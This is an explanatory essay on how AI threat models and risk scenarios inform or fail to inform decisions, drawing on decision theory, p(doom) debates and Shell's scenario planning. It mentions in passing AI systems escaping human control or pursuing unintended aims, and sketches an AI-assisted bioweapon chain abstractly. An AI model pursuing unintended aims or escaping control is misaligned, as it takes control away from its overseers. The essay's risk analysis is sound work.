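# When AI Threat Models Change Decisions and When They Only Explain

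## What AI threat models and risk scenarios are, and what their authors want from them

An AI threat model describes the steps by which an AI system could lead to a specific serious harm, including who or what causes it. A risk scenario is a longer, looser narrative of how events could unfold towards harm. It may contain several threat models and need not be a prediction. AI companies, independent researchers and governments write both. The dangers they describe range from terrorists using a chatbot as a tutor to AI systems escaping human control. Such an analysis can lead a company or government to choose differently, but it can also inform readers about a danger without helping them decide what to do.

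JD Vance, the US vice-president, seems to have been in that second position in May 2025. A month earlier, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had published *AI 2027*, their best guess at how superhuman AI would arrive, with one ending in which the race to build it continues and another in which it slows. Vance then told Ross Douthat of the New York Times, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI #117*). Axios' *First look* (2026) names the paper as *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance did not know, and said that if America paused and China carried on, Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

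Readers have drawn opposite lessons from that exchange, and few pieces of writing about AI reach a vice-president. Still, the vice-president had read the scenario and had a say in the matter, but he had no answer to the obvious question about it. This was partly because Kokotajlo and colleagues had not tried to supply one. They wrote that their scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they were aiming at predictive accuracy.

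### From software security to AI catastrophe

The phrase "threat model" comes from computer security, where an analysis that stopped there would count as half finished. Engineers who build a program have to guess how somebody might attack it. By the 1990s they were drawing those guesses as trees, with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it as leaves. In 1999 two Microsoft employees, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, sorted the attacks on their company's products into six kinds, including posing as another user and tampering with data. Many of their colleagues developed the practice over roughly the next decade.

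One of those colleagues was Adam Shostack, now a security consultant. His *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) reduces the work to four questions: what the team is working on, how it could fail, how the team will respond, and whether it did the job well. The team can respond to a risk by mitigating it, eliminating it, accepting it or transferring it to someone else. The threat modelling may be over once the team has found the problems and added them to its backlog, the list of pending work. Sometimes the team decides to leave something out. In Shostack's example, a team drops its plan to collect pictures of identity documents on a sign-up page because it would have to protect them forever and would never look at them again.

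Practitioners call the failure to reach the third question "Admiration for the Problem." The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which Shostack and fourteen others signed, lists it among the habits that spoil the work. Shostack warns in a footnote of a related problem, in which analysts afraid of missing a threat that appears only when parts of a system interact examine larger and larger views of it. The people doing the work have less and less influence over what those views contain, so they can act on a smaller share of the analysis.

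AI safety researchers borrowed the term "threat model" from software security, where a team owns its product, is already changing it, and can usually fix a flaw within weeks. They applied it to systems that did not exist yet and that somebody else would build. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher speaking in a personal capacity, defines a threat model as an account of how people come to build very powerful AI, joined to an account of how that AI leads to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. The first account matters because a remedy has to work on the systems people actually build, and the second helps researchers find a remedy. Shah also acknowledged in his slides that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either.

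Security engineers usually picture a hacker, but in many AI threat models no human wants the harm. The AI system itself causes it, because training gave it aims its developers did not intend.

In 2022, Zachary Kenton and seven colleagues at DeepMind reviewed the published threat models for *Clarifying AI X-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). They discussed the strengths and weaknesses of each model and sorted the models by the technical cause of the catastrophe and the path from that cause to the catastrophe. Then they looked for one threat model that everybody in the group found plausible. They concluded that alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, may agree more than their public disputes suggest. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) collects the review, the underlying literature survey, and the team's other posts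 on the subject.

Kenton and colleagues wanted to clarify the case for existential risk so that researchers could come up with better projects and rank them. Their review was close to the security tradition in that the people doing the analysis were also the people who would act on it. But it was not designed to help a company decide whether to release a product, which is a very different decision from a research team's choice of its next project.

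Writers on AI risk have never settled on one meaning of "threat model". Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, uses the term only for paths to existential catastrophe. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the security sense and applies the term where an adversary intends the harm. The definition at the start of this section covers both uses because it requires a specific serious harm and a cause, which may be a terrorist, a careless company or the AI system.

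### One danger, described in four ways

A threat model for AI-assisted biological weapons might start with a person who has ill intent and little training. This person asks an AI model questions and gets guidance that used to require an expert. With that help, the person completes practical work that amateurs normally fail at, nobody notices in time, and people fall ill. Each step is also a place to intervene. The AI company can train its model to refuse or watch for suspicious accounts, suppliers can check who is ordering materials, and health services can get faster at spotting outbreaks. The threat model doesn't include an estimate of how likely this whole sequence is.

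A risk scenario adds dates, characters and circumstances to the same chain. In one version, a company under pressure from a rival cuts its testing short. Thieves copy the model and remove its safeguards, and eight months later a small group uses the copy to build a weapon while health officials are busy with something else. This story combines two threat models, one for the theft and one for the weapon, and adds a link that neither includes alone, which is that commercial pressure made both easier. Convergence Analysis defines a scenario more abstractly, with or without a narrative, as a combination of values for a few uncertain features of the world, such as how soon human-level AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe.

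A forecast is a claim about what will happen that can later be scored against what does happen. "There is a 30 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 a released model will double novices' success rate at a set laboratory exercise" is a forecast, and it needs no story about thieves or terrorists. Each event a writer adds to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true in full. Alignment researchers have said that so few of them wrote concrete stories partly because anything concrete is almost certainly wrong somewhere. Kokotajlo, talking to Lawfare's podcast, called AI 2027 a "scenario forecast", a hybrid that can be criticised both as a scenario and as a forecast.

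The fourth description is a risk model: one or more scenarios together with estimates of how likely and how severe the harm is. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the French non-profit SaferAI, take their idea of risk from a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who defined it as three things together: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. (Shah's slides use "risk model" for a path to catastrophe with no numbers attached. The risk-management sense is the more useful one to keep.)

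Estimates let a decision-maker weigh the expected harm from AI against the cost of a safeguard, which the chain of steps alone does not allow. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people a year make a serious attempt at a biological weapon, that one attempt in 100,000 succeeds without AI and one in 20,000 with it, and that a success kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year without AI (100 × 1/100,000 × 10,000) and 50 with it, so the decision-maker can compare the cost of the safeguard with 40 additional expected deaths a year.

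A company can learn about only one of those inputs, the change in the success rate, by testing its model. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to estimate AI risk largely stop at such tests. They point out that a capability score is an input to a risk model, and that a decision-maker can learn little about harm from the score alone. They do not insist on precise figures everywhere. Britain's National Risk Register, for instance, uses standard scores to place threats ranging from pandemics to cyber attacks on a grid of likelihood against impact.

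They also hold that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. That is right when a safeguard means holding back a product for six months, or cutting off biologists who have honest uses for it, but it is too strong when the safeguard is easy to adopt. Shostack's software teams routinely fix flaws without working out a probability, because the fix takes an afternoon. Similarly, if a company could block the novice's path with a filter that legitimate users never noticed, the list of steps would be reason enough to do it.

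### What the writers say they are for

People who publish these analyses usually state their aims, which differ more than the documents' appearance suggests. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their aim in AI 2027 is to predict. Kenton and colleagues wanted to explain a mechanism, so that other researchers could see which technical fault leads to which disaster.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the successor to *AI 2027*, is meant to persuade. This second long scenario, published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A", is presented as a recommendation and not a prediction. Kokotajlo and others wrote both scenarios, in the same step-by-step detail, but a reader who treated them alike would misread at least one. Events that depart from *AI 2027* count against it, whereas the writers of Plan A can reply that people should have followed their plan.

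Other writers want to test a plan. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined how well authorities could enforce European competition law under different assumptions about AI, such as how fast it develops, how capable it becomes, and how many companies or states are in the lead. This is a stress test, which checks how a proposed policy would perform in several different futures. Convergence Analysis, which describes the study, recommends the approach because predictions about AI have a poor record. In a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasts of AI progress narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament, skilled forecasters and subject experts argued for months about the risk of extinction from AI, but their views did not converge.

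Stress tests are hard to run in full because the number of possible futures multiplies with each added assumption. Hua and Belfield's assumptions combine into 486 different worlds, so they varied one feature at a time, which can hide interactions between features. For example, most people would prefer powerful AI to arrive later, and most would prefer it to be easy to make safe. But if it is easy to make safe, an early arrival might be better, and looking at the two features separately would not reveal that.

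The most demanding aim is to trigger an action. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers must build risk models, independent experts audit them, and a regulator compares the results with a limit on tolerable risk that society has set beforehand. The comparison helps determine whether the developer may deploy the system. Of the five purposes, this is the only one where someone decides what each result would mean before anyone knows the result.

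Writers often have more than one aim, and readers may not take a scenario as its writers intended. As well as forecasting, Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped that AI 2027 would start a broad conversation about how to steer towards good outcomes. The critic se gyges objects, in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, that the public broadly takes the piece as a recommendation whatever its writers intended, and that many people see in it a warning about competition with China.

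### Who decides, and between what

These analyses can change a decision only if somebody has options to choose from. Managers at an AI company can train a more powerful model or hold off. They can release a finished model to everybody, restrict it to customers they have vetted, or add safeguards such as filters and monitoring. They can also tighten security to prevent the model from being stolen. In 2023 the paper *Model Evaluations for Extreme Risks* proposed using tests for dangerous abilities to guide these decisions on training, deployment and security, and also to keep policymakers informed.

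Companies have since written part of this into frontier safety frameworks, their published policies for assessing and reducing severe risks from their most capable models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds that these policies generally include tests for particular abilities, because certain abilities are thought to precede certain risks. It judges that methods for managing risk after a model has left its developer are less mature. In the biological example, the company runs out of options at about the point where the novice stops using the model and starts work.

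Governments can act further along the chain, and more slowly. They can pass laws, for instance requiring suppliers to check their customers or AI companies to assess their models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on its signatories to model systemic risks. Governments can also fund work such as disease surveillance or research into AI systems that engineers can prove are safe. They can test models themselves and negotiate with other governments. Some, including Britain's, have commissioned scenarios to help them plan.

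The plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* depends on that last option. In its story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. No single reader can choose such an outcome, however convincing the scenario. Vance faced the same difficulty when Douthat asked him about a pause by the United States. He said he could not judge whether China would pause as well.

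## When information changes a choice: the test from decision theory

Vance might have given Douthat the same answer after reading a second or a better scenario. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to check in advance whether an analysis could change a choice. An analysis is decision-relevant if at least one of its possible results would make the decision-maker choose a different option. The computer scientist Daphne Koller gives the other half of the rule in her teaching notes, *Value-of-Information*: "There is no value-of-information if you will not change your decision."

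Ronald Howard of Stanford named the idea, and *The Value of Information in War* credits him with inventing information value theory in 1966, though parts of the theory are older. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey sketched the central theorem in two unpublished pages in the 1920s, and statisticians proved versions of it in the 1950s and 1960s.

The value of information is the average, over the possible results, of the best expected utility after each result, minus the best expected utility now. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with likelier outcomes counting for more. In symbols, where *r* stands for a result and *a* for an option:

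VOI = Σ P(*r*) × max EU(*a* given *r*) − max EU(*a*)

"Max" means that the decision-maker takes the best option. In the first term she picks after seeing the result, and in the second she picks without seeing it. Skyrms points out that the two terms differ only in the order of picking and averaging, and the difference can never be negative if the information is free, since she can always ignore it. The difference is zero only if every result leads to the same act, or if she already knows what the result will be.

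### A company with a model that may be dangerous

Suppose an AI company is about to offer a new model for a year, and its managers must decide whether to add strong safeguards. The figures are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars. The safeguards cost 10. A dangerous model will cause a loss of 100 without them and 20 with them, and a harmless one will cause no loss. The managers put the chance that the model is dangerous at 0.2.

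Without safeguards they expect to lose 0.2 × 100 = 20. With safeguards they expect to lose 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14, so they should add the safeguards. The two options are equally good when 100*p* = 10 + 20*p*, which gives *p* = 0.125, so adding safeguards is the better choice only when *p* is above 0.125.

| Chance of danger | Expected loss without safeguards | Expected loss with safeguards | Better option |
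|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 11 | No safeguards |
| 0.125 | 12.5 | 12.5 | Equal |
| 0.2 | 20 | 14 | Safeguards |
| 0.35 | 35 | 17 | Safeguards |
| 0.4 | 40 | 18 | Safeguards |

Now a risk team reports that danger is twice as likely as everyone believed. At 0.4 the case for safeguards is much stronger, and the managers do exactly what they were going to do. A reassuring report that put the chance at 0.05 would change their choice, because the safeguards would then cost more than they saved. (For a company that started at 0.05 and had no safeguards, the alarming report would be the one that mattered.)

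If the managers could find out for certain whether the model was dangerous, they would add safeguards only if it was, losing 30 in all in that case and nothing otherwise. The chance of that is one in five, so they would lose 6 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 14 − 6 = 8, and no study of the model's danger can be worth more than that.

Real studies are less conclusive. One might be equally likely to return a figure of 0.35 or 0.05. (The two have to average 0.2, or the managers should have started from a different figure.) After 0.35 the managers add the safeguards and expect to lose 17. After 0.05 they leave them out and expect to lose 5. The average is 11, compared with 14 without the study, so the study is worth 3. But a study that can only return figures above 0.125 is worth nothing, however careful it is, because the managers add the safeguards whatever it finds. If it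 is equally likely to return 0.15 or 0.25, they expect to lose 13 or 15, which still averages 14.

In these sums, a loss of 100 counts as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 10. That is reasonable for a company risking money it can spare, but much less so for a catastrophe. When people are averse to risk, the "worth" of information can mean either the rise in expected utility or the most they should pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* proves that these two measures are guaranteed to rank studies the same way across separate decisions only if utility rises in proportion to money. In one of its examples, two departments are equally cautious about risk, but over a range of levels of caution, the first department's study ranks higher on one measure and the second's ranks higher on the other. A laboratory comparing a biology study with a security study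 could find the same disagreement, and would do better to ask what it should pay for each.

### What the formula takes for granted

The managers in the example are unusually well placed to use the study. The choice is still open, they have the authority to make it, and they could carry out either option. The study's result could fall on either side of 0.125, and they will have it before the launch. If any one of these conditions failed, the study would be worth nothing to them.

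In practice, these conditions often fail. If the chief executive has promised investors a Monday launch and will not go back on it, the decision has been made, even if the launch is days away. A study given to a research team is no use until that team persuades someone who can stop a launch. If the law already requires strong safeguards, the company has only one option, so a study cannot change its choice. A late result is hardest to make up for when a company has published the model for anyone to download, because it cannot recall the copies. Waiting for a study can also do more harm than the study is worth. If the study would delay the launch by a month, and the delay would lose 4, the managers should launch without it, since it is worth only 3.

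Whether a result can change a decision depends on the people deciding as well as the evidence. Skyrms notes that the proof requires a decision-maker who is certain to learn correctly from the result and then pick the best act. His counterexample is a "compulsive loser" who learns correctly and then picks the worst one. Companies probably have a milder version of this problem. Suppose the study returns 0.05, which favors removing the safeguards, but they stay on because no manager wants to be the person who removed them. The study had no value for that company from the start, even though its possible results fell on both sides of the threshold.

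The philosophers Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that "look before you leap" is poor general advice. They recommend instead that you "make your act depend on the answer to a question". Managers can apply this before commissioning research by listing the possible results and what they would do after each one. If they would do the same thing whatever the result, they can save the money.

A further assumption is that finding something out does not change it, and AI researchers have special reason to worry about this one. Skyrms illustrates it with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked for the last time whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says he lit it a little while ago to check. A published threat model would have a similar defect if it taught a would-be attacker which steps to concentrate on.

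Shostack's software teams usually meet all of these conditions. Vance did not, because he was unlikely to learn from any scenario about AI whether China would pause too.

### Four cases that strain the definition

Some analyses are useful because they add an option. A threat model might show that a company could disrupt one step in the chain with a filter that costs 2 and cuts the loss from a dangerous model from 100 to 40. If the chance that the model is dangerous is still 0.2, the managers expect to lose 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 10, compared with 14 under their best previous option. The filter lowers their expected loss by 4 even though their estimate of the danger has not changed.

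The formula misses this gain because, as Skyrms says, the proof assumes that the same acts are available before and after the inquiry. The formula could still account for the gain if someone had already thought of the filter and the managers were only unsure whether it would work, but if nobody had thought of it, there was no probability to revise. The plain definition works better here, since it counts the analysis as decision-relevant because it led the managers to choose differently.

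Adding a good middle option can also make an argument about probabilities pointless. The filter beats both of the old options whenever the chance of danger is between about 0.03 and 0.4. The study that could return 0.35 or 0.05 was worth 3 before, but it is now worth nothing, because the managers would use the filter after either result.

An analysis can be valuable even when it confirms the existing choice. In the original example, the study returns 0.35 half the time, the managers keep the safeguards, and an outsider sees no change. The study was still worth 3 when the managers commissioned it, because the other result would have saved them 6. An outsider judging the analysis therefore needs to know what the company would have done with a different result, and company announcements rarely include this. If no other result was possible, or the managers would have ignored it, they are making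 symbolic use of the analysis, citing it to justify a choice they had already made.

Timing is easier to handle if the options include dates. "Add safeguards in March" and "add safeguards in September" are different options if something can go wrong in between. In the example, the safeguards reduce the expected loss over the year by 6, so if costs and dangers are spread evenly through the year, having them six months sooner is worth about 3. A change of date should count as a changed decision only if it affects the outcome. Otherwise, an analysis that moved a meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday could count as having changed a decision.

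The most awkward case is a choice that several causes would each have produced. Suppose a company plans to launch without safeguards, but in the same month it receives a worrying threat model, a demand from its insurer and news of an accident at a rival. Any one of these would have been enough to make it add safeguards. Without the threat model, the company would still have added them, so on a strict reading the threat model changed nothing. The same is true of the insurer's demand and the accident, yet with none of the three, the company would have launched without safeguards.

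It helps to ask the question as of the start of the month, when nobody knew that the insurer would write or that the rival would have an accident. If there was a one-in-ten chance that neither would happen, the threat model had a one-in-ten chance of making the difference, and it was decision-relevant to that extent. Afterwards, the most anyone can say is that the threat model was sufficient but not necessary. People who credit a law or a company policy to a single report usually have evidence that the report was sufficient, but not about whether it was necessary.

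### Changing a belief without changing a choice

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out which events would most change people's minds about AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then named events, each at least 10 per cent likely, that would shift that probability a lot. The events, arranged by date, form a tree with a revised probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

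The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, filtered them, and had eight superforecasters spend about 20 minutes on each remaining question. The forecasters estimated how likely the event in the question was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The researchers used those estimates to calculate how much, on average, learning the answer would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction. A question about an event that would be shocking but almost certainly won't happen tends to score low.

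By that measure, questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on public forecasting sites. For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even the best question, about AI systems unintentionally killing more than a million people and the world failing to respond effectively, would remove only 6.3 per cent of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The second-best, about AI systems keeping large numbers of people from their money, from voting or from moving around, would remove 3.6 per cent. Most of that score came from one forecaster, who gave the event a 0.5 per cent chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying on the rankings because so few people took part.

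The experts in the survey put the chance of extinction at about 17 per cent on average, against 0.25 per cent for the superforecasters, and the two groups wanted different evidence. The experts' most informative question was whether, by 2070, the world would still lack a very capable AI system that reliably did what people intended. It scored 14.7 per cent with the experts and 0.4 per cent with the superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from the same institute, similarly reports that sceptics would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, while the worried camp cares more about progress in alignment research. A committee with members from both camps could therefore commission a good study that changes the views of only one camp.

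McCaslin and colleagues use "value of information" to mean how far an answer would move a forecaster's belief, whether or not anybody would act differently. This is not the quantity in the managers' example. In *CruxBench*, a test of how well AI models come up with informative questions, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) explain that the belief measure equals the decision-theoretic one when a person's reward follows a logarithmic scoring rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened. The belief measure is therefore right for somebody whose only decision is what probability to state. Dai and colleagues also note that different measures can rank the same questions differently.

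In the managers' example, two studies can remove about the same amount of uncertainty even though only one is useful for the decision. One is equally likely to return 0.35 or 0.05, while the other returns 0.14 nine times in ten and 0.74 the rest of the time. Both average 0.2, and each removes between 15 and 16 per cent of the managers' uncertainty on McCaslin and colleagues' measure. The first study is worth 3, but the second is worth nothing, even though it could return 0.74, the highest result from either study. Both of its possible results are above 0.125, so the managers would use the safeguards either way.

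The trees can still be useful for policy. McCaslin and colleagues place them at the start of a longer process, in which forecasters later estimate which policies would reduce the risk and at what cost, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists conditional policy forecasts among its work. Forecasting what would happen under each of two laws allows a direct comparison, whereas a forecast of whether an event will happen must be combined with the probability at which someone would change their choice.

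### Does anyone need to know the probability of doom?

The same gap underlies a long argument over "p(doom)", slang for a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. According to *Stop talking about p(doom)*, people use the term for several different probabilities and so end up arguing about different things. Even if everyone meant extinction this century, would it matter whether the figure was 5 per cent or 50?

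In *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization*, the blogger harsimony argues that any probability of doom from 1 to 99 per cent leads to much the same priorities. Above 1 per cent, in harsimony's view, AI is already the largest existential risk, and people should quickly try as many approaches to safety as they can. Harsimony challenges readers to name a project they would fund at 90 per cent but not at 5 per cent.

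Carl Shulman, who works on setting priorities, replied that his experience was the opposite. He would rather have "robust broadly credible values" for the risk than billions of dollars to spend on reducing it, mainly because whether an action is good or bad can depend on those values. For example, a government considering a race to build advanced AI has to weigh the danger of an accident against the danger of a rival getting there first and misusing it.

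Invented numbers can illustrate Shulman's point. Suppose racing doubles the chance of an accidental catastrophe but removes a 6 per cent chance that a rival causes one deliberately. If the chance of an accident without racing is 2 per cent, the total risk is 4 per cent with racing and 8 per cent without it. If the chance of an accident without racing is 10 per cent, the total risk is 20 per cent with racing and 16 per cent without it. Accident estimates of 2 and 10 per cent are both within harsimony's range, and they lead to opposite choices.

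In reply, harsimony said that what counts is how far people can reduce the risk, and that cutting it either from 10 per cent to 1 or from 99 to 90 would multiply the expected value of the future by ten. That is wrong for the first cut, which raises the chance of survival from 90 per cent to 99, a factor of 1.1. But harsimony's underlying point stands, because each cut adds nine percentage points to the chance of survival, so a funder who could buy either should value them equally.

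They are mostly talking about different decisions. Someone dividing a fixed budget among safety projects only needs to rank them, and if a higher p(doom) makes every project more valuable in the same proportion, the ranking does not change. A company or government is usually weighing safety against something else, such as a delay or a rival's lead. Those drawbacks do not shrink when the risk does, so a change in p(doom) can change the choice. The managers in the safeguards example faced this second kind of decision.

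If Shulman is right, there should be values of p(doom) at which decisions change. Mo Putera looked for these thresholds in *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive had passed the test, because someone had listed which governance strategies made sense if it arrived before about 2030 and which made sense if it arrived later. Putera found no such list for p(doom). Shulman had named the kinds of decisions that would change, but not the probabilities at which they would change. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a well-known analysis of the risk, had raised his estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent. Putera could not tell whether Carlsmith's recommendations had changed, and Carlsmith had written that the specific numbers were not his main point.

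Even with a threshold, somebody has to supply a believable estimate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), say that nobody can, because there are no past cases of AI causing extinction from which to calculate a rate and no tested theory from which to derive one. That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the tournament where months of argument failed to produce agreement, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more.

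A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never forecasts below 1 per cent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with confidence that the first was better. So a forecaster could overstate the probability of rare disasters for a whole career without anyone being able to prove it.

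Their objection is narrower than the title suggests. They allow that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, but they object to governments relying on them, because governments owe the people they restrict a justification that those people could not reasonably reject. Their objection is also compatible with Shulman's claim that credible figures would be enormously valuable, since they say that no such figures exist. The tournament's estimates fall on both sides of the invented 6 per cent threshold, which is when information is worth most, if anyone can get it.

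Gathering more evidence is not automatically the answer either. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem about free information fails for people whose beliefs are a range of probabilities rather than a single figure, under the plausible rules for how such people should choose. This includes anyone who puts the risk at "somewhere between 0.4 and 12 per cent".

Two ways round the problem do not need a better number. One is to look for options, like the cheap filter, that are best across the whole disputed range. The other is to consider the possible levels of risk separately instead of averaging them. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates added uncertainty about each input to Carlsmith's model. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6 per cent, but he thought averages were misleading here and stressed that the true risk was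 more likely than not below 3 per cent. Putera credits this model with unusually concrete advice to funders, which is to prepare at least two strategies, one for a high-risk world and one for a low-risk world, and to spend much more on finding out which of them we live in. The same reasoning applies to the managers' study. Their starting figure of 0.2 was an average of 0.35 and 0.05, and the study was worth paying for because the best choice was different at each of those two figures.

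In the same discussion, harsimony granted that p(doom) has a "promotional role", since it gives other people a sense of the size of the problem and may bring more of them to work on it. A rough figure is enough for that, and no particular decision has to depend on it.

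## How an analysis can matter without settling a choice

The idea that an analysis can be useful without deciding anything is much older than the argument about p(doom). Carol Weiss, a sociologist who worked extensively with the US government, thought most social research influenced policy this way. In 1977 she wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Carrie Conaway, a former chief research officer of the Massachusetts education department, quotes the line in a recommendation for educators. She thinks this kind of use is probably far more common than direct use, and much harder to observe and measure.

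In 1979 Weiss described seven ways of using research, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. Later writers usually reduce them to three. Instrumental use settles a particular decision. Conceptual use, which Weiss called "enlightenment", changes how people understand a problem. Symbolic use justifies a choice already made or a position already held.

### One threat model, three uses

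In one threat model, a novice uses an AI system to make a biological weapon. Managers at an AI company who are deciding this month which answers to block might read that one step is very hard without expert guidance, and block answers about that step. This is instrumental use, which Weiss thought was rare. Her conditions for it include those from the safeguards example, such as an open decision and a timely result, but the findings must also be clear and must not conflict with strong political interests. She found that when a study did directly affect a decision, the decision was usually minor and narrow.

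Suppose a health minister reads the same threat model when she has no decision to make. She had thought of AI-assisted terrorism as a matter for AI companies, but she notices that the novice has to buy materials from somebody. Eighteen months later, her officials propose that suppliers should check their customers, and she immediately understands why. This is conceptual use, and she might not remember the threat model if a researcher asked her why she backed the proposal.

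A third reader is a company that has already decided to keep its AI model private so that rivals cannot copy it. Its press office quotes the threat model in the announcement. A ministry facing criticism might commission another threat model so it can say it is looking into the matter. Both uses are symbolic, but they may still affect what happens. Weiss observed that research has a better chance of making a difference when partisans are ready to fight for it.

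Weiss thought most social research influenced policy through enlightenment, but she did not think this was always good. She warned that the idea is comforting because it suggests the truth will win without any special effort. In practice, wrong ideas spread along with right ones, and sensational studies take attention from important ones. So much research is also in circulation that advocates of almost any policy can find some to support them.

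### Shell and the managers' picture of the world

The best-known case for changing how people think comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Wack, who had led the team that wrote scenarios for its senior managers, described a decade of work there in *Scenarios* (1985). Shell had been planning with six-year forecasts that assumed current trends would continue. Wack's team first tried combining the obvious uncertainties, such as fast or slow economic growth and higher or lower taxes on oil. The managers were used to risk, since they regularly decided whether to spend millions drilling a well that might be dry, but they could not use these scenarios.

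For the next set of scenarios, in 1972, the planners asked what each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia, for example, had enormous reserves but could not usefully spend all the income from them, so it would do better to leave some oil in the ground. The planners concluded that a supply crisis and a steep price rise were coming, probably around 1975. They also wrote scenarios in which business went on as usual, to show managers how much would have to go right. One depended on three extremely unlikely conditions: explorers would have to make lucky finds in every oil region at once, producing countries would have to willingly deplete their reserves for their customers' benefit, and nothing could go wrong that required spare capacity.

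The scenarios impressed top management, but over the following months Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. He concluded that scenarios affect decisions only if they change the mental model of the world within which each manager acts, which he called a "microcosm". So the team designed the 1973 scenarios around what managers worried about. It told those in charge of exploration that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and those in refining and sales that theirs would become a low-growth industry. In October 1973 the Arab oil embargo began, and prices soared.

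Wack's account is good evidence of what he was trying to do, but weaker evidence that it worked. He admits that the events of October convinced any managers who still had doubts, so nobody can tell how many the scenarios would have persuaded by themselves. He also judged his scenarios by whether people acted on them. He wrote that the first, exploratory scenarios were meant to produce understanding, not action, but he regarded them as a step toward scenarios that would help managers decide.

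Wack still made some predictions, although Shell's approach "has never really been about predicting the future", according to Harvard Business Review (2013). In 1973 his team told managers that a rapid price rise was certain, but that it did not know when the rise would come or how large it would be. He compared this to knowing, after heavy rain on the upper Ganges, that the water will reach the foothills in two days and Benares several days later. A writer on AI could look for similar certainties, such as the fact that a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

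In *Why Model?* (2008), Joshua Epstein, who builds computer models of epidemics and societies, lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model. One is to explain, and his example is plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but cannot give the date of the next one. Others are to guide data collection, put bounds on what might happen, reveal which uncertainties matter most, and educate the public. An AI threat model could do any of these. If it shows that the outcome depends mainly on whether a novice can complete one piece of laboratory work, researchers know which experiment to run next.

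When people ask Epstein whether he can validate his model, he replies, "Can you validate yours?" Anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already using a model, but has not written down its assumptions. His reply is a good answer to an official who dismisses AI threat models as speculation and then relies on a hunch that nothing much will happen. It is a weaker defence of a long narrative scenario. Epstein values written models because other people can change one assumption and see what follows, which is seldom possible with a story. His list of purposes for modelling also includes some that are close to decisions, such as demonstrating trade-offs and offering options in a crisis.

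### Does a new picture lead to a new choice?

The case for illumination is that people's choices depend on the options they can see and the consequences they can imagine. Scenarios change what people see, so by this argument they also change later choices.

The first premise is true but incomplete. Managers cannot choose a filter that nobody has thought of, and Wack's managers could not prepare for a crisis that their picture of the oil market did not include. But choices also depend on incentives and authority, and a reader who sees the danger may have no good way to respond. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 studies of scenarios, cites research suggesting that managers may reject a scenario if it describes a threat they can do nothing about. A minister in a small country could react the same way to a scenario about a race between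 the United States and China.

As for the second premise, scenarios often repeat concerns people already have. The same review describes an American commission's study of 20 sets of national security scenarios, which found that they mostly extended current concerns and rarely considered anything startling. Shell had this problem too, even though Wack's team had seen the danger from oil producers sooner than most. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from the company's scenario archives, finds almost no mention in them of the environmental effects of burning oil, and no discussion of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere until the late 1980s.

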